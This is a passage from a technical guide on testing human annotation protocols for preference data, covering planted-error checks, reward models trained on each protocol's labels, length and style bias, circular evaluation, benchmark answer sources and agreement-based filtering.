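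Two protocols for judging translations were tested with the same planted errors. Under the older one, annotators mark and classify every error, and a formula typically subtracts one point for a minor error and five for a major one. Under the newer one, which *Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced, annotators mark errors and then choose a score themselves. Annotators marked more of the planted errors under the older protocol, but they scored the unaltered translation above the damaged one in only 78% of cases, compared with 86% under the newer protocol. Part of the reason may be that an unmarked error doesn't affect the formula's score, while annotators who choose their own score can lower it without marking anything.

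Adding AI highlights to the newer protocol had mixed effects:

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that annotators marked | 56% | 71% |
| Unaltered translation scored higher than the damaged one | 86% | 76% |
| Average number of marks on an unaltered translation | 0.85 | 2.19 |
| Agreement between annotators' scores (rank correlation) | 0.376 | 0.533 |

The overall pass rate for these checks was slightly higher with the highlights, but it is an average of three measures, including the one that dropped in the second row. With the highlights, annotators marked more of the planted errors and agreed more on the scores, but they were less likely to score the better translation higher. The average score for damaged translations was 52.6 under both protocols, while the average for unaltered ones fell from 79.5 to 75.8 with the highlights. The unaltered translations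 had natural errors too, so some of the additional marks on them were probably correct, and the figures don't give a false-alarm rate or a d′. The results without highlights come from the earlier study, so differences between the annotators could explain part of the drop.

For preference labels, a team can directly measure how much an error affects annotators' choices. The team plants an error in one of a pair of responses, then shows the altered pair to some annotators and the original pair to others. Suppose annotators choose the first response 70% of the time under either protocol when it has no planted error. When it contains a false citation, annotators choose it 62% of the time under the old protocol and 40% under the new one. The error therefore lowers the rate by 8 percentage points under the old protocol and 30 under the new one. If most annotators under the old protocol mention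 the false citation when the team asks them afterward, they noticed it but gave it little weight.

The team has to decide before the test how serious each planted error is, because a wrong dose of a medicine should reverse almost every choice, while a misspelled name in a reference should reverse very few. The team can also plant some of the serious errors in the longer, better formatted response to get more pairs in which style favors the worse answer.

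## Testing a protocol by the reward model it produces

Most preference labels are used to train a reward model, so a team can also judge a protocol by the model trained on its labels. This test can reveal differences between protocols that agreement and label accuracy do not show, because systematic errors harm training more than random ones.

The team sets up a group of annotators for each protocol, as in a gold-set comparison, but the groups can label random halves of one pool instead of the same pairs. It trains a copy of the same base model on each group's labels, with the same settings, then tests both reward models on held-out pairs whose correct responses were determined without using either protocol. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the correct response the higher score.

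Training has random elements, such as the order of the pairs, so two runs on the same labels give slightly different reward models. The team should train several reward models per protocol, each with a different random seed. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a gap of 1.5 points between two single runs could easily be chance, but the same gap between two averages of five runs probably isn't. Extra seeds don't show how much the result depends on which annotators did the labeling. To measure that, the team can split each protocol's annotators into several groups and train a separate reward model on each group's labels.

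### How training treats random and consistent errors

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard pairwise loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For one labeled pair it is

loss = log(1 + e^(rejected score − chosen score))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and it approaches zero as the chosen response pulls ahead. If annotators choose one kind of response over another with probability q, the average loss is lowest when

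score gap = log(q / (1 − q))

If annotators choose the correct response 90% of the time, the reward model therefore learns to score it 2.2 higher than the incorrect one. If they choose it 70% of the time, the gap is 0.85. Random errors shrink the gap but don't reverse it unless annotators are wrong more often than right.

A consistent bias toward length can reverse it. The table compares three sets of labels, using the shared-cue example, where the longer response is correct in 60% of pairs. The comparison assumes the reward model can recognize both length and correctness and has unlimited labels to learn from.

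| Labels | Label accuracy | Agreement | Gap for the correct response when it is longer | Gap when it is shorter | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors only | 63% | 53% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 100% |
| Strong reliance on length (s = 0.8) | 63% | 84% | 2.94 | −1.73 | 60% |
| Weak reliance on length (s = 0.2) | 72% | 62% | 1.39 | 0.41 | 100% |

The first two sets of labels are equally accurate, but one produces a perfect reward model and the other produces one that always prefers the longer response. The set with the highest agreement gives the worst result. With these numbers, the reward model goes wrong once annotators follow length more than a third of the time, and so does a large panel's majority vote. Similarly, Reidsma and Carletta's simulated network was robust to random mistakes but reproduced patterned ones.

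Real reward models score below the 100% in the table because length is much easier to recognize than correctness. They are also trained on limited data, and a gap of 0.53 takes many more labels to learn than a gap of 2.2, so random errors add to labeling costs even when they leave no lasting bias.

### The annotation experiment in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, ran an experiment close to this design while building a large preference dataset at the company Skywork AI. They compared three protocols:

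- Annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses.
- Annotators also saw notes that language models had written about the pair. The notes gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, which qualities the user probably wanted, and a guideline for judging that particular pair.
- Annotators had the notes and followed the full protocol, which let them use search engines and leading language models. They had to search when a task involved checking facts, and to have a language model run any code. They could not leave the decision to a language model.

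The same annotators used all three protocols, so the researchers gave them a different subset of the data for each one to prevent them from remembering pairs. The subsets had a similar mix of tasks, objectivity and controversy, and when the researchers trained a reward model on each subset before the experiment, the results differed by at most 0.6 points. For each protocol, they then started from the same reward model, trained on a filtered seed dataset, added the newly labeled data, and measured the average score on a set of benchmarks.

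| Training data | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seed data only | 71.0 | |
| Plus pairs labeled from the responses alone | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Plus pairs labeled with the notes | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Plus pairs labeled under the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Labeling with the notes scored 0.7 points higher than labeling from the responses alone, which is about as much as the subsets could differ. The full protocol scored another 2.1 points higher, more than three times that difference, so its advantage is probably real. But the table gives only one score per protocol and no margin of error, and if the annotators used the protocols in this order, practice may explain part of the gain.

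The annotators, the training method and the starting model were the same, so the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the protocol, but it doesn't show which part of the protocol helped. Searching for a claim may have made annotators more accurate, but asking a language model about it may have passed on that model's preferences. To save time, the project also had language models judge many objective responses as correct or incorrect before an annotator saw them, and raters who see an AI's verdict can make mistakes by following it, as happened in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment. Annotators could also discard pairs they couldn't decide. If they discarded different kinds of pairs under different protocols, the reward models were trained on different data as well as different labels.

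Some evidence suggests that the gain did not come only from annotators copying language models. When Liu and colleagues had language models curate the data without human guidance, the score rose by 0.1 points. In a longer test with eight rounds of curation, the score reached 74.2 when language models and a reward model filtered the data, and 79.0 when human labels guided the filtering. If annotators had merely passed on the models' judgments, the results should have been closer. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the annotators could use tools that some of the automatic judges lacked. Separate scores for benchmarks with verifiable answers and benchmarks labeled by language models would have helped, but the published table has only the average.

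The project's annotators, who numbered fewer than 20, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each. At that rate, labeling 10,000 pairs under each of two protocols for such a test would take about two months.

### Circular tests

The usual way to test a reward model is to hold back some of the labeled pairs and see how many it predicts. This is a poor way to compare protocols, because a reward model that has learned the annotators' bias will predict their other labels well. In the shared-cue example, the two reward models would score as follows:

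| Reward model trained on | Old protocol's labels (s = 0.8) | New protocol's labels (s = 0.2) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old protocol's labels | 91% | 64% | 60% |
| New protocol's labels | 63% | 72% | 100% |

Each reward model scores higher than the other on labels from its own protocol. If the team tests each model only on held-out labels from that model's protocol, it will compare 91% with 72% and keep the old protocol. GPT-4's score rose for the same reason when the annotators who wrote the answer key had seen its suggestions.

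New annotators do not solve the problem if they use the same cues. Liu and colleagues trained separate reward models on about 40 public datasets or mixtures of them. The model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons correctly predicted 69.4% of other Chatbot Arena votes, the best result of any model. It scored only 58.4 on a test of resistance to style and 52.2 on RewardBench 2. A model trained on a mixture from the Allen Institute for AI scored 71.4 and 66.7 on those tests but predicted 63.1% of the votes. The datasets differ in size and subject as well as in who labeled them, so voters' taste for style is not the only possible explanation. If the team's aim is to predict votes, the first model is better.

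The same project has a less obvious case of circularity. Its researchers compared labeling methods by how often each matched their human-verified reference labels. On objective pairs, people without language-model tools matched 81% of the time, and language models guided by similar human-labeled examples matched 93% of the time. But the people who made the reference labels had used language-model tools themselves, so the 12-point difference may reflect better judgment or just the use of language models in both sets of labels.

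Held-out pairs can also resemble the training data in ways unrelated to the protocol, so a protocol's advantage on one batch may not hold on the next. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of Meta's reward models was right on 72.5% of the test pairs from the latest batch in its training data, but on only 57.2% of those from the next batch, although the annotation guidelines had hardly changed.

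### Where benchmark answers come from

A public benchmark avoids the most direct kind of circularity, since the team's own annotators did not label it, but its answers still depend on a source such as human votes or automatic checks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces PPE, a benchmark that uses both. One part has 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes, and the other has questions in subjects such as math and coding whose answers a program can check, with 32 responses to each question from the same language model. RewardBench 2 covers six areas. In most of them, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

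| Test | Source of the answers | Main risk when comparing protocols |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | Unit tests, answer keys and other automatic checks | Leaves out questions that a program can't check |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | A program, then a manual check | Covers a narrow skill |
| RewardBench 2, math | Majority vote, then a manual check of every item | The checkers can make mistakes |
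| RewardBench 2, factuality | Two language models that agree, with spot checks | Both models may make the same error |
| PPE, human preference | Votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users | Voters may reward style |

The factuality test relies on agreement to establish the correct answer. Since language models make many of the same errors, a protocol that reproduces those errors could score too well. Automatic checks are the safest source of evidence about correctness, but they can't show which of two correct answers is kinder or clearer. The team needs a separate sample of users to judge that.

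For a protocol meant to reduce reliance on style, *RM-Bench* (2024) is the most relevant of these benchmarks. Its response pairs differ in small ways, such as a few changed words that introduce a factual error, and it varies the style separately. In the easy pairs the correct response has the more attractive style, in the normal pairs the styles match, and in the hard pairs the wrong response has the more attractive style. Liu and colleagues report these scores:

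| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The first reward model scores below chance when style favors the wrong response, although it scores 94.3 on the original RewardBench. The drop from the easy score to the hard score measures how much a reward model relies on style, just as comparing pairs with short and long correct answers measures this in annotators. If a new protocol works, the drop should shrink mainly because the hard score rises. A team that looks only at the average could miss this, because the easy score may fall at the same time.

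### From benchmark accuracy to a better language model

An accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to a better language model. The simplest way to use one is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Benchmark scores predict best-of-N performance well. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on choosing among 16 responses, and the models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. RM-Bench scores are also positively correlated with best-of-N gains in code and math.

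Benchmarks predict the results of reinforcement learning less reliably. When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the reward models with very low benchmark scores produced poor results. But those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some with top scores did not help at all because they had started from a different base model than the language model being trained. A team comparing protocols should therefore build its reward models on the same base model as the language model it plans to train, and should not assume that three more points on a benchmark will improve that language model.

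Frick and colleagues used nine well-regarded reward models to choose training examples for the same Llama model, then collected 12,190 blind votes from human users on the resulting models. Four of the nine did not improve the model. Across these nine reward models, PPE scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the votes, while scores on the original RewardBench had a negative correlation. Because there were only nine, the 95% interval around 0.77 is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95.

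The evidence is also somewhat circular, because Chatbot Arena users supplied both the final votes and the part of PPE that predicted them best. When the researchers adjusted the final votes for style, that part predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness part did equally well. Voters' taste for style may therefore explain a little of the match.

Accuracy can fail as a guide because it measures only which response scores higher, not by how much. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the language model is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. In their experiments, where a strong reward model stood in for human judgment, a perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores improved the language model more slowly than less accurate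 ones. The spread of scores had a correlation of 0.83 with early improvement, which rose to 0.94 when spread was combined with accuracy. They still consider accuracy desirable, since an inaccurate reward model is more likely to misdirect a long training run.

The choice of test responses also matters. One reward model was right on 76% of pairs from a public dataset but on 59% of pairs written by the language model being trained. Another was right on 63% of the public pairs and 66% of the language model's pairs. The first was more accurate on the public pairs, but reward models with its pattern of accuracy turned out to train language models poorly. A team should therefore include responses from its own language model among the test pairs.

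Errors also differ in how much harm they do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reports that a wrong score has little effect if the language model almost never writes the response being scored, and that an unfairly low score for a mediocre response can even speed up learning by steering the model away from it. Accuracy measures that weight errors by their likely harm usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, but their correlation with those results could still be weak. By this reasoning, a bias toward length is probably among the more harmful errors, because any language model can easily write longer answers.

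*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example in which accuracy hid a difference of this kind. It compares two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. Their accuracy differed by no more than 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks, but a language model trained with one kept improving, while the same language model trained with the other got much worse. An AI judge compared the written reasons with reference explanations. On one benchmark, the reward model with the bad outcome gave the wrong reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other. A typical wrong reason was to prefer a comforting reply because it had bullet points. Two reward models are too few to establish that wrong reasons caused the failure, and a written explanation may not reflect how the model chose. But the result is what one would expect if a benchmark has too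 few pairs in which a cue such as bullet points favors the worse response.

In tests of version 12 of Meta's chat model, a reward model preferred the new version's responses more than 70% of the time, yet users of the live product engaged with them less. The share of responses with emoji had jumped in versions 11 and 12. Meta changed its annotation guidelines and training data, and emoji use came back down.

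The most direct test of a protocol would be to train a language model with each protocol's reward model and compare the resulting language models. Liu and colleagues trained language models with their finished reward models and got better results than with earlier ones, but they did not repeat this for the three annotation protocols. It is therefore unknown whether the full protocol's 3.2 points would have led to a better language model.

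### Filtering labels by agreement

Many teams use agreement to decide which labels to keep. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset of ratings, up to five people rated each response, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed most. It also removed annotators who often disagreed with others. These steps removed about half of all annotations, and weighted kappa for helpfulness reached 0.706. Its successor, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, kept the three most similar preference labels and dropped pairs whose average was close to a tie. A reward model trained on the remaining data scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest score at the time. That model also combined two training methods, so its score does not show how much the filtering contributed.

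Nie and colleagues tested the filtering itself. Three annotators judged each pair of chat responses by how engaging they were. The researchers trained reward models on the unanimous pairs only, on all the labels including contradictory ones, or on one randomly chosen label per pair. They tested each on single labels and on unanimous ones:

| Training labels | Accuracy on single random labels | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
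|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Filtering the training labels made almost no difference, as the loss function would predict if most of the errors were random. One label per pair did as well as three at a third of the cost. Filtering the test labels made a large difference, because the benefit of training was barely visible without it. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, then

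measured gain = (1 − 2e) × true gain

With 30% of the labels wrong, a true gain of five points appears as a gain of two. A second type of reward model gave similar results. Nie and colleagues caution that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

The best case for using agreement as a signal is that unanimous labels are much more accurate than single ones when errors are mostly independent, so a team can use them to detect improvements that noise would otherwise hide. Filtering for agreement may also help training. Liu and colleagues noticed in early experiments that reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to rely on features such as text format, though they did not study this closely enough to publish figures.

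The benefit depends on how much annotators rely on a shared cue. In the shared-cue example, keeping only the pairs on which three annotators agree has these effects:

| | Weak reliance on length (s = 0.2) | Strong reliance on length (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs kept | 42% | 76% |
| Label accuracy, before → after filtering | 72% → 93% | 63% → 68% |
| Longer response chosen, before → after filtering | 64% → 78% | 91% → 99.8% |

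The filter removes most of the errors when reliance on length is weak. When reliance is strong, it makes the labels slightly more accurate but removes nearly every pair in which annotators chose the shorter response. The remaining pairs give a reward model almost no examples from which to learn that a shorter response can be better, and a test set built the same way would not reveal the problem.

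It also matters which reward model the labels have to agree with. Liu and colleagues had people check the labels that an automatic filter kept. People agreed with 72% of them when the filter used the better of two older reward models, 71% when it used both, and 84% when it used a reward model trained on human-verified labels.

Filtering also changes which questions remain. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that agreement is likely to be high when one option is clearly better, as with a good and a bad copy of the *Mona Lisa*, and ask whether maximizing agreement is a sensible aim for comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs in which annotators had called one response much better, because people so often reversed their milder preferences. This makes the test steadier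 but leaves out close decisions.

Keeping the disputed pairs does not guarantee that a reward model will learn to treat them as disputed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored the two responses in a pair about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label.
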